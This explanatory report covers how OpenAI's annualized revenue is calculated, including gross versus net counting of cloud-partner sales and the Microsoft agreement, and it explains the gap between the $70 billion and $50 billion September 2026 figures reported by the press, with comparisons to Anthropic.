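# OpenAI's annualized revenue and the $18 billion gap reported in October 2026

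## What annualized revenue measures and how sales through partners are counted

On 8 October 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. Nine days earlier, press reports had put the figure at $68 billion or nearly $70 billion. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the gap came mainly from an attempt to compare OpenAI directly with its rival Anthropic, according to the Reuters story KSL published as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*.

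Both numbers are annual projections from a short period of recent sales, not money that OpenAI had taken in over a year. Each projection depends on how the company scales up those sales and on how much of a customer's payment it counts when a cloud partner makes the sale. A cloud partner is a company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google that sells an AI company's models through its own cloud service.

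### Annualized, recurring and recognized revenue

Annualized revenue, also called the revenue run rate, is recent sales scaled up to a full year. The simplest formula multiplies one month's sales by 12. If a company sold $5 million of software in June, its annualized revenue at the end of June is $60 million, whatever it sold in the other eleven months. By the same formula, OpenAI's figure of nearly $50 billion corresponds to roughly $4 billion of sales in a month.

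Some companies annualize four weeks of revenue instead of a month. The technology analyst Evans (2026) describes Anthropic's figure as revenue from the previous 28 days multiplied by 13. The Decoder, citing the technology news site The Information, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic use this method, except that Anthropic multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12. The choice between four weeks and a month makes far too little difference to explain a gap of $18 billion or $20 billion. Thirteen 28-day periods cover 364 days, while multiplying a month by 12 gives 372 days' worth of sales for a 31-day month and 336 for February. If daily sales were perfectly even, the monthly method would overstate a year's revenue by at most about 2% or understate it by at most about 8%.

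OpenAI calculates annualized revenue in two parts, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. It takes the money from active subscriptions in a period such as a month or a quarter, then adds a full-year projection of customer usage based on recent usage. This does not quite match The Decoder's account, in which Anthropic, not OpenAI, treats subscriptions separately. The two methods give nearly the same answer as long as the usage data cover about a month.

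Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is a narrower measure. Strictly, it is the yearly value of continuing subscriptions, excluding one-off orders and anything customers pay for only as they use it. The press often uses the term loosely to mean annualized revenue. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news site Axios that OpenAI's "annual recurring revenue" was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, used both "annualized revenue" and "ARR" for that number.

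Recognized revenue is what a company records for a past period under accounting rules, which for US companies are generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). The company records revenue as it delivers the product or service, so a customer who pays $12,000 in January for a year's subscription adds $1,000 to recognized revenue each month. KSL reports revenue for the second quarter of 2026 of $6.7 billion for OpenAI and $11.5 billion for Anthropic. Those amounts cover a completed quarter and are not annualized.

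GAAP does not define annualized revenue, so a company can choose its own formula, change it, and decide how much of it to explain. Young, fast-growing companies often use the measure because last year's sales are a poor guide to their current size. Mills argues that investors in public markets will prefer actual revenue.

### When annualized revenue and a year's sales differ

Larkfield is an invented company that uses software to translate documents. In an ordinary month it earns $60,000 from subscriptions and $40,000 from customers who pay by the page, or $100,000 in all. The table compares its full-year sales with the annualized revenue it could announce in four different years.

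| Larkfield's year | Sales over the 12 months | Month that Larkfield annualizes | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month ordinary | $1.20 million | Any ($100,000) | $1.20 million |
| One large order in September | $1.25 million | September ($150,000) | $1.80 million |
| Busy in term time, quiet in summer | $1.20 million | October ($130,000) | $1.56 million |
| The same seasonal year | $1.20 million | July ($10,000) | $0.12 million |
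| Growth of 10% a month from January | $2.14 million | December ($285,000) | $3.42 million |

The large order comes from a law firm that pays $50,000 in September to have its old archive translated. Multiplying the month's revenue by 12 treats this one-time job as if it recurred every month, so the $50,000 adds $600,000 to annualized revenue. Larkfield's ARR in the strict sense stays at $720,000 because no one has taken out a new subscription.

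OpenAI's two-part method, as Landymore describes it, would give Larkfield the same $1.80 million, made up of $720,000 for subscriptions and 12 times September's $90,000 of usage. Projecting from a shorter period increases the distortion. If the whole archive job fell in the last week of September and Larkfield projected usage from that week alone, its annualized revenue would be about $3.8 million. Landymore doesn't say what period OpenAI's usage data covers.

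In the seasonal year, Larkfield's customers are schools. It sells $130,000 in each of nine months and $10,000 in each of the three summer months. Its annualized revenue rises thirteenfold between July and October, even though nothing about the business has changed.

Growth makes annualized revenue harder to interpret, because the figure can be too high as a measure of past sales and too low as a forecast. Larkfield's annualized revenue in December is 60% higher than its actual sales for the year. As a forecast, it is exactly right if monthly sales stay at December's level. If sales keep growing by 10% a month, Larkfield will sell about $6.7 million in the following year, nearly twice the annualized figure. If customers leave, it will sell less than the annualized figure.

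OpenAI started 2026 with $20 billion in annualized revenue, according to KSL. Its revenue for all of 2025 was $13.1 billion, according to a passage from The Information quoted by the newsletter writer Parekh in *AI*. Both numbers can be correct because the company was growing. Someone who mistook the annualized figure for 2025 revenue would overestimate that year's sales by about half.

### Gross and net reporting

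Before a company can multiply a month's revenue by 12, it has to decide what counts as a sale. This is simple for a direct sale, because the customer pays the AI company, which records the payment. It is less simple when a customer buys Claude or an OpenAI model through a cloud provider, because the provider takes the payment and shares it with the AI company.

In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), Francine McKenna, an accounting professor who writes the newsletter The Dig, explains the two ways to record a sale through a partner. In her example, a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service. Under gross reporting, which Anthropic uses, the AI company records all $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. Under net reporting, the AI company records only the part it keeps.

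Suppose that the provider's cut is $20 and that the AI company spends $50 on computing and staff to deliver the service. (Both amounts are invented.) The two income statements look like this:

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud provider's cut | −$20 | (already left out) |
| Computing and staff | −$50 | −$50 |
| Profit | $30 | $30 |

The cash flows and the $30 profit are the same under both methods, but revenue is a quarter higher under gross reporting, at $100 instead of $80. This lowers the profit margin from 37.5% to 30%, so a company that reports gross looks larger but less profitable per dollar of sales. The difference also affects any measure based on revenue, including annualized revenue and the price investors pay per dollar of it.

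The method matters more when the AI company keeps a smaller share of sales made through partners. A gross-up adjusts a net figure upward to what it would be under gross reporting. It multiplies the company's net revenue from those sales by 1.25 if the company keeps $80 of every $100, and by five if it keeps only $20.

OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft was of this second kind. When a customer bought $1 worth of OpenAI's models through a cloud partner, OpenAI counted its 20-cent cut as revenue, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic counted the whole dollar for a similar sale. One of Albergotti's sources estimated in April 2026 that gross reporting would add as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's annualized revenue. If OpenAI kept 20% of every such sale, that $8 billion would be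 the other 80%, so customers would have been spending at a rate of $10 billion a year, of which OpenAI counted $2 billion. This calculation is rough because, as Albergotti notes, the percentages vary between partnerships.

The same change of method would affect Anthropic's revenue much less, because the company keeps most of what customers pay through partners. A source familiar with its finances told Axios that a switch to net reporting would lower its revenue by about 6% to 10%.

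### The principal and agent test

Under ASC 606, the part of GAAP that covers revenue from contracts with customers, a company that controls the service before the customer gets it is a principal and must report gross revenue. If it only arranges for someone else to provide the service, it is an agent and must report net revenue.

Control is easy enough to judge with a crate of goods in a warehouse, and much harder with a model that runs in a data center and answers over the internet. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the US rules, therefore lists three indicators of control. RevenueHub, an accounting reference site, sets them out:

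- The company is primarily responsible for delivering the service that the customer was promised.
- The company carries inventory risk, meaning that it stands to lose if it has obtained the service and no customer buys it.
- The company has discretion in setting the price.

One question about responsibility in Deloitte's *Revenue Recognition*, a guide for accountants, is whether the company has the resources to fix a fault itself or must rely on a third party. Software has an equivalent of inventory risk. Under the board's 2016 update to the rules, which PwC reproduces, a company that commits to buy a service before it has a customer for it may already control that service. A cloud provider would be in that position if it promised to pay for a fixed amount of model use and then had to find buyers.

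Deloitte's *10.4 Contracts in Which the Entity Is a Principal and an Agent* describes an example from the standard that is close to the AI case. A company sells recruitment services together with access to another company's database. The customer licenses the database directly from its provider, which also sets the price and provides technical support, and the recruitment company buys no access in advance. The recruitment company is therefore an agent for the database access, which it reports net, and the principal for its own recruitment work, which it reports gross. The board confirmed in 2016 that the test applies to each distinct service, not to the contract as a whole, according to Deloitte's *10.1 General Considerations*. So one company can properly report some of its sales gross and others net.

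When customers buy an AI model through a cloud provider, either company can be the principal under this test. If the AI company sets the price, the customer accepts the AI company's terms, and the provider collects the money for a commission, the AI company is the principal and records the full $100. If the provider sells the model as its own service, under its own contract, and is responsible when it fails, the provider is the principal and the AI company records only what the provider pays it.

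Anthropic told CNBC that it is the principal and that cloud partners are a distribution channel, according to the newsletter Savvymonk. The Decoder reports that OpenAI treats Microsoft as the primary provider for sales on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Savvymonk quotes OpenAI's revenue chief, Dresser, as saying, "We report Microsoft rev share net," and adding that this was closer to the standards for a public company. That claim is too strong as a general rule, because public companies must report gross revenue wherever they are the principal.

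Mills writes that both companies comply with GAAP. McKenna told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts and the case their teams make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The indicators leave room for judgment because no single one is decisive and they can conflict.

Deloitte's *C.9 Principal-Versus-Agent Considerations* notes that the rules also do not directly cover a seller that doesn't know what the intermediary charges customers. The rules on uncertain payments do help such a seller decide what to include in revenue. An AI company that receives a fixed percentage of each sale could calculate the customer's price from its share, but one that receives a flat fee per use could not, and would have trouble reporting gross revenue.

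### How OpenAI counts sales through partners

Reports from before October 2026 broadly agree on how OpenAI counted its sales. It recorded direct sales to customers in full, even though it owed Microsoft 20% of its revenue under their partnership. The Decoder and the passage in Parekh both say that OpenAI states its revenue before that deduction. For sales that Microsoft made on Azure, Microsoft collected the customer's payment and paid 20% of it to OpenAI. OpenAI recorded only that 20%, which is separate from the 20% it owed Microsoft. OpenAI was thus reporting gross revenue on its own sales and net revenue on Microsoft's, much like the recruitment company with its database.

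Microsoft's customer terms support this treatment. Azure customers reach AI models through a catalog called Microsoft Foundry, which Microsoft divides into two groups. Microsoft hosts and sells the models in one group itself, under its own product terms and with its own support and service guarantees, and bills for them as Microsoft services. Microsoft's *Foundry Models frequently asked questions* places OpenAI's models on Azure in this group. Customers who use these models have a contract with Microsoft, and a claim on it if they have trouble with one. Microsoft therefore looks like the principal on the indicator of responsibility.

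Claude is in the other group, models from partners and community. Microsoft bills for these through Azure Marketplace, its store for other companies' products, and refers customers to Anthropic's own commercial terms. That fits Anthropic's claim to be the principal, though not perfectly, since Microsoft also sends customers to its own support staff for help with Claude. The price indicator is less clear, because Microsoft says that model providers set the prices and license terms for models reached through its hosted connections, without limiting this to the partner group. Even so, the two companies' models come with different contracts on the same cloud service, and the difference is consistent with their accounting.

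Axios and Reuters described OpenAI's practice differently in October 2026. Mills wrote for Axios that OpenAI "records only its share of certain partner sales." Reuters, in a story carried by KSL, reported that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, does not include revenue from sales through cloud partners such as Amazon's AWS and Alphabet's Google Cloud. If OpenAI keeps $20 of McKenna's $100 sale, it would record $20 in revenue under the Axios description and nothing under a literal reading of the Reuters one.

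A change of contract may account for part of the conflict. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that it would no longer pay OpenAI a revenue share, and the same term appears in OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains that these payments were on OpenAI products that Microsoft resells on its cloud. After they ended, OpenAI's share of a new sale on Azure was zero, so a method that counts only OpenAI's share would count nothing. Both descriptions of Azure sales could therefore be true at different dates, with OpenAI counting a 20% share before the change and no revenue after it. The phrase "only its share" may have stayed in use after the share ended. In September, Axios still gave Microsoft as its example, citing The Information, which had described the 20% arrangement in March.

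That does not settle how OpenAI counts sales through Google and Amazon, the two partners that Reuters named. Google can hardly have made much difference in September, since OpenAI's head of channel sales, Colleen Kapase, told Haranas (2026) in November that the company was "just starting that Google experience." Amazon matters more. On 1 December OpenAI (2026) said that its models had been running on Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, for less than six months, and had grown faster there than any other provider's. Those sales began in June at the earliest, after the March and April reports on how OpenAI counts partner sales, so those reports may not apply to them.

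Reuters was probably using shorthand, and OpenAI probably leaves out the full amount that Amazon's customers pay but counts its own share. If Amazon owes OpenAI money for the use of its models, GAAP requires OpenAI to record that money as revenue, gross or net. The Axios wording also agrees with Albergotti's sources and Dresser's statement, at least on the principle of counting a share. But the literal reading is possible for annualized revenue, because OpenAI defines that figure itself and no accounting rule would stop it from leaving out Amazon's payments. The contract between OpenAI and Amazon would show which company is the principal and how they divide each sale. OpenAI's December announcement mentions credits for customers and joint engineering support, but no revenue split.

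## OpenAI's reported revenue up to August 2026

OpenAI's annualized revenue grew from about $6 billion in 2024 to more than $40 billion in mid-August 2026. Some of the figures in between come from OpenAI's announcements and others from unnamed people who spoke to the press, and they do not all count the same things. The August figure included money from Microsoft that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April.

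### From $6 billion to $40 billion

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in a January 2026 blog post that annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. According to LexisNexis' *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025*, she wrote that this growth closely followed the company's computing capacity, which rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts over the same period.

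Other sources give slightly different numbers for 2024. When OpenAI announced in June 2025 that it had reached $10 billion, *Mark Cuban says OpenAI 'earned every penny' of the $10 billion* (Paoli, 2025) put the 2024 figure at $5.5 billion. OpenAI said that the $10 billion covered its consumer products, its ChatGPT products for businesses, and its API, which other companies use to build its models into their own software. It is unclear from that list whether OpenAI also counted its share of Microsoft's sales on Azure. That share was small in 2024, when The Information put it at about $170 million a year, or 5% of an annualized revenue of $3.4 billion.

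OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $13 billion by August 2025, according to Epoch AI (2025), a research group that collects AI companies' revenue data. The Information later reported $21.4 billion for the end of 2025 and $25 billion for the end of February 2026. Reuters repeated both numbers in *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026) but could not verify them.

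The February figure is the only one in the series with a published formula. According to Muppidi in *Sources*, OpenAI multiplies the last four weeks' revenue by 12. That covers only 336 days, not a full year. Multiplying the same revenue by 13 would give about $27 billion.

| Date | Annualized revenue | Who gave the figure | What is known about its basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $6 billion | Friar, in January 2026 | No formula given |
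| June 2025 | $10 billion | OpenAI | Consumer products, business products and API |
| August 2025 | $13 billion | Epoch AI | Collected revenue data |
| End of 2025 | More than $20 billion | Friar, in January 2026 | No formula given |
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | The Information's source | Probably the same as for February |
| End of February 2026 | $25 billion | The Information's source | Last four weeks times 12 |
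| Mid-August 2026 | More than $40 billion | Bloomberg and The Information | Included Azure revenue that had ended |

### The April report of missed targets

OpenAI's growth seems to have slowed in the spring of 2026. In mid-April its revenue was still around $2 billion a month, according to *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections* (Nusca, 2026). That is about $24 billion a year, no more than in February.

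On 27 April, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several of its monthly revenue targets earlier in the year, as well as an internal goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Star-Telegram's *One OpenAI report just gut-punched the entire AI trade* (2026) adds that Friar had reportedly told the board that OpenAI might struggle to pay for its computing contracts if revenue did not grow faster.

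Friar and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed the story in a joint statement. "This is ridiculous," they said, adding that they agreed on buying as much computing capacity as possible. In the part that the Star-Telegram quotes, they respond to the suggestion of a rift between them but not to the claim about targets.

Shares in companies that depend on OpenAI fell the next day. Roytburg (2026), in *OpenAI's bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*, reports that Oracle fell roughly 5%, CoreWeave 7% and SoftBank nearly 10%, while the Nasdaq lost more than 1%. The Star-Telegram reports falls of 3.5% for CoreWeave and as much as 11% for SoftBank, probably because the two stories used prices from different times of day. Chipmakers also fell, including Nvidia (3.3%) and AMD (5.5%).

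Oracle has a five-year, $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing capacity. CoreWeave also rents capacity to OpenAI, and SoftBank owns between 11% and 13% of the company. Roytburg puts OpenAI's total computing commitments at about $600 billion, which makes sense only if revenue roughly doubles every year. In February, OpenAI projected more than $280 billion of revenue for 2030, according to Fortune (2026). Reaching that from 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion requires growth of about 85% a year for five years. A few months of missed targets therefore raised doubts about whether OpenAI could pay its suppliers.

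Investors had already shown this worry in the winter. *Oracle said it was 'highly confident in OpenAI's ability to raise funds'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a sell-off in Microsoft's shares in late January, after the company disclosed that OpenAI accounted for 45% of its $625 billion backlog of commercial orders. On 2 February, Oracle posted on X that it was confident OpenAI would meet its commitments. Oracle's shares, which had been rising, closed 2.8% lower.

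Some investors thought the April reaction was excessive. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management, which owns a stake in OpenAI, pointed out that the Journal had not made clear whether OpenAI missed its ordinary projections or more ambitious stretch targets, or by how much. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, called the article largely a rehash and argued that OpenAI was losing customers to Anthropic and Google's Gemini but the industry was not weakening. That would explain a fall in Oracle's shares better than a fall in Nvidia's, because Nvidia also sells chips to OpenAI's competitors.

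OpenAI and Microsoft had announced a new agreement earlier that Monday, which could have contributed to the fall. But Bloomberg was reporting the deal that morning, New York time, so US investors had most of a trading day to react before the Journal's story appeared.

### The new agreement with Microsoft

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI published the same list of terms for their agreement. The terms ended Microsoft's 20% payments to OpenAI on Azure sales and kept OpenAI's 20% payments to Microsoft.

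| | Before the agreement | After the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft sells $100 of OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft pays OpenAI $20 | Microsoft pays OpenAI nothing |
| OpenAI sells $100 of its products directly | OpenAI pays Microsoft $20 | OpenAI still pays $20, through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Sales through other clouds | Microsoft has exclusive rights to sell the models | OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider |

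The companies' statements say only that OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft "at the same percentage", which *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives as 20%. The payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress. Microsoft also keeps a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI's products will normally appear on Azure first.

Bloomberg describes the deal as an exchange in which Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights and stopped making payments to OpenAI. OpenAI lost its income from Azure sales but could now sell through Amazon and Google. It also benefited from a cap on its own payments to Microsoft, the size of which the companies did not publish. Muppidi and Holmes report in *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal* that OpenAI might otherwise have paid Microsoft as much as $135 billion by 2030. Subtracting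 the $97 billion saving leaves about $38 billion in payments.

The cap does not change OpenAI's annualized revenue, because OpenAI states that figure before the capped deduction. The end of Microsoft's payments lowers annualized revenue even if customers buy as much as before.

### The $40 billion figure in August

In mid-August 2026, Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion. That was roughly double the figure for the end of 2025, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* notes. Vesti.az's *OpenAI рассчитывает удвоить выручку до $40 млрд* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the Bloomberg report, attributes the growth to coding tools, subscriptions, advertising and the company's main customer business. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said annualized revenue had risen more than 20% in July, according to Benzinga's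 *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*.

A person with knowledge of the figure later told The Information that it included the revenue OpenAI used to receive from Microsoft's Azure sales, according to *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026). Dina says this revenue stopped around April.

This is hard to reconcile with the usual formula, because the payments ended in April and four weeks of sales in July and August would not include them. Dina does not explain the discrepancy. Whoever prepared the figure may have added the share that OpenAI would have received under the old terms, perhaps to keep the number comparable with earlier ones, or the Azure part may have come from older data.

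The Azure share was probably about $2 billion of the $40 billion August figure. It would be that much if it was still 5% of annualized revenue, as in 2024, and the estimate that one of Albergotti's sources gave in April also implies about $2 billion. Without this revenue, the August figure would have been around $38 billion.

OpenAI's revenue, which offers a rough check, was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, according to Sacra's *OpenAI* (2026). If April's sales were $2 billion and sales then grew at a steady rate, June's were about $2.5 billion, or $30 billion annualized. Growth of 20%, Brockman's minimum, would bring that to about $36 billion at the end of July. To pass $40 billion by mid-August, OpenAI needed either another 12% of growth in two weeks or an addition to its current sales. The old Azure revenue would cover about half of the difference,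 and growth above Brockman's minimum could cover the rest.

The August figure also depended on customers continuing to spend at the same rate while prices were falling. Benzinga, citing the Financial Times, reports that prices for leading US models had dropped by almost a quarter since mid-July. After a drop of that size, customers who pay by use must buy about a third more to keep OpenAI's revenue from them level.

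### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

Anthropic's annualized revenue was $1 billion in December 2024 and $3 billion in May 2025, Paoli reports, a month before OpenAI announced $10 billion. Anthropic then reported $30 billion in April 2026 and $47 billion in May. According to Epoch AI (2026), it reached $65 billion by the end of July, and the two companies' combined total was $105 billion, which leaves $40 billion for OpenAI.

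Quarterly revenue, which is not annualized, shows the same reversal. KSL reports that Anthropic's revenue exceeded OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) cites the prospectus figure of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, so Anthropic's first-quarter revenue was about $4.8 billion.

| Revenue in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
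|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $5.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | $11.5 billion |
| First half | $12.4 billion | $16.3 billion |

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from one quarter to the next, while OpenAI's grew by 18%. Four times Anthropic's second-quarter revenue is $46 billion, close to the annualized figure the company reported in May.

Anthropic reports gross revenue on sales through cloud partners, which makes its lead look larger than it would under OpenAI's method. According to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese-language account of what Reuters found in the prospectus, customers spent about $2.16 billion through Amazon and Google in 2025, or 47% of Anthropic's revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Reuters calculated that the two partners kept about $351 million of this, or 16%. That is 7.6% of Anthropic's total revenue. Subtracting the same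 share from Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 leaves about $10.6 billion, still far more than OpenAI's $6.7 billion.

The gap also remains if OpenAI reports revenue gross, as Anthropic does. Albergotti's source estimated that this would add as much as $8 billion a year, or $2 billion a quarter, which would bring OpenAI's second-quarter revenue to as much as $8.7 billion.

### The dispute over how Anthropic counts partner sales

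The accounting mattered more in April, when the two companies' revenues were closer. In a memo to staff on 12 April, which soon leaked to the press, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, accused Anthropic of making its revenue "look bigger than it is", as Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) reports. She objected that Anthropic counts the money that Amazon and Google keep. OpenAI estimated the overstatement at about $8 billion out of $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products*.

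Anthropic had no immediate comment for Axios. Its defense, according to Drecksler (2026), is that it follows GAAP as the principal in these sales. It records the partners' cut as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. In its prospectus, Anthropic also argues that it is the principal because it sets the price and delivers the service.

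In June, Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors as well as employees that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic again replied that it was the principal.

Dresser was right about the direction of the difference but probably overstated its size. At 16 cents on the dollar, the partners' cut would be only $4.8 billion even if all $30 billion had come through them. If 47% had come through them, as in 2025, the cut would be about $2.3 billion. The $8 billion estimate could be correct only if the partners' share of each dollar had risen steeply in early 2026.

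The method used determines which company was larger in April. The table below uses OpenAI's figure of $25 billion from the end of February, which is close to Nusca's figure for April.

| Annualized revenue in April 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| As each company reported it | $25 billion | $30 billion |
| Both gross, using Albergotti's source | Up to $33 billion | $30 billion |
| Both net, using Anthropic's 2025 accounts | $25 billion | About $28 billion |
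| Both net, using Dresser's estimate | $25 billion | $22 billion |

In Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, describes an accounting arms race between OpenAI and Anthropic. Rolfes says "neither is reporting on a basis that would survive a Big Four audit", meaning an audit by one of the four largest accounting firms. This criticism is fair for annualized revenue but too harsh for gross reporting itself, which Anthropic kept in its prospectus.

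### Why investors wanted a direct comparison

OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to go public by August 2026. Anthropic hoped to list in October, while OpenAI was considering a delay until 2027, according to Vesti.az. Investors would therefore see Anthropic's market price and detailed accounts first, and could use them to value OpenAI. PitchBook (2026) expected Anthropic's disclosed gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, to become the benchmark for pricing OpenAI's shares.

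Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic can go badly wrong if the two companies count revenue differently. PitchBook cites a valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic, about 20 times the $47 billion in annualized revenue that the company reported in May. If OpenAI grossed up its revenue by $8 billion, an investor using the same multiple would value it about $160 billion higher, even though it had earned no more money.

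Bloomberg warned in its August report that OpenAI and Anthropic might calculate annualized revenue differently. To calculate OpenAI's revenue the way Anthropic does, an investor had to know how much customers were paying for OpenAI's models through cloud partners, an amount OpenAI's own figure leaves out. Microsoft collects the money for sales on Azure and since April has not owed OpenAI a share of it, so outsiders cannot use that share to work out the total.

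## The reports of 29 September and 8 October 2026

On 29 September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue for September was nearly $70 billion. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported nearly $50 billion for the same month. OpenAI had published neither figure, so both reports relied on unnamed people or private documents.

### The Axios report and its repetition

The Axios story cited "sources familiar with the financials". In it, Mills reported three things about OpenAI's third quarter, which began on 1 July:

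- Annualized revenue had grown by more than 70% since the start of the quarter, to almost $70 billion.
- Revenue from business customers had more than doubled over the same period.
- OpenAI had added more consumer revenue during the quarter than in all of 2025.

Mills noted that Axios could not immediately learn about OpenAI's expenses. The story did not mention who had calculated the figure or whether it counted sales through cloud partners gross or net.

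The accounting method mattered because the story also gave Anthropic's annualized revenue, about $65 billion in July and still rising, so readers could easily conclude that OpenAI had nearly caught up. Less than four weeks earlier, Axios had warned that Anthropic's $65 billion and OpenAI's $40 billion were not directly comparable, and had calculated that even if Anthropic switched to net reporting, it would still be $19 billion to $21 billion ahead. The new figure therefore implied that OpenAI had closed a large gap within weeks, unless the accounting basis had changed.

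There was another reason to suspect that the method of counting had changed. If OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown by 70% to reach $70 billion, it must have been about $41 billion at the start of July. But it was only just passing $40 billion in mid-August, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026). If both figures were counted the same way, annualized revenue would not have grown at all in those six weeks, although Brockman had said that it rose by more than 20% in July alone.

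Other outlets quickly repeated the number. The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026) appeared about three hours after the Axios story, and The Next Web followed on 1 October, citing Axios. Such repetition adds no evidence. In a story that KSL carried on 8 October, Reuters wrote that it and other media had reported the figure, and that OpenAI had indicated it to investors at "a separate event". Axios had not mentioned this origin, and other reports dispute it.

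### The Financial Times report and its confirmations

The Financial Times based its story on documents shared with OpenAI's financial backers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. In those documents, OpenAI put its annualized revenue at close to $50 billion at the end of September. At least four other news organizations reported the same figure that day.

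| Report | Annualized revenue | Stated source |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, 29 September | Nearly $70 billion | Sources familiar with the financials |
| Financial Times, 8 October | Close to $50 billion | Documents for OpenAI's backers |
| CNBC, 8 October | Confirmed the Financial Times figure | A person familiar with the matter |
| Axios, 8 October | $50 billion | No specific source for this number |
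| Reuters, 8 October | Almost $50 billion | A person familiar with the matter |
| The Information, late on 8 October | Approaching $50 billion | What OpenAI had told investors |

*相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*, a Chinese-language account by 鲍, reports that CNBC confirmed the figure. A source also described how investors had received it. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that company officials gave the $50 billion figure during an investor presentation. This is compatible with the Financial Times' account, since the documents could have been the presentation itself or accompanied it.

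Citing its own source, Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue for September was almost $50 billion. Reuters credited the Financial Times with reporting the figure first.

On the afternoon of 8 October, Mills wrote in Axios that the $70 billion figure had been an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue for investors who wanted a figure calculated by Anthropic's method. The September story did not include this explanation. CNBC's source similarly said that the network's earlier figure of $68 billion counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships. Wheatley's source added that the newer figure was based on net revenue.

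These confirmations are good evidence that OpenAI gave investors a figure of nearly $50 billion, but weaker evidence about its sales, because they mostly come from what OpenAI told investors and the unnamed sources may overlap. None of the reporters cited audited accounts for the quarter.

### Growth of 77% and 107%

Along with the lower figure, Wheatley reports, OpenAI gave investors third-quarter growth rates for annualized revenue of 77% overall and 107% for its enterprise business, which sells to companies and other organizations. In August, OpenAI had told investors that growth had accelerated since it launched new models in July, but it gave no supporting figures, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026).

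Both rates agree with the Axios report of 29 September, which gave them as more than 70% and more than 100%. They also roughly agree with Friar's statement, which Dina cites from The Information, that annualized revenue grew 70% between the end of June and the end of September. The events of 8 October therefore changed the reported level of revenue but not the growth that Axios had reported.

The lower figure and the 77% growth rate also fit what else is known about OpenAI's sales. If annualized revenue grew 77% to $50 billion, it was about $28 billion at the end of June. At a steady rate, that is 21% growth a month for three months, in line with Brockman's statement about July. The table below applies the same calculation to both September figures, using 70% growth for the higher one. It assumes steady growth and divides each month's annualized revenue by 12 to estimate that month's sales.

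| | Lower figure, 77% growth | Higher figure, 70% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue, end of June | $28 billion | $41 billion |
| End of July | $34 billion | $49 billion |
| End of August | $41 billion | $59 billion |
| End of September | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| Implied sales for the third quarter | $10.5 billion | $14.8 billion |

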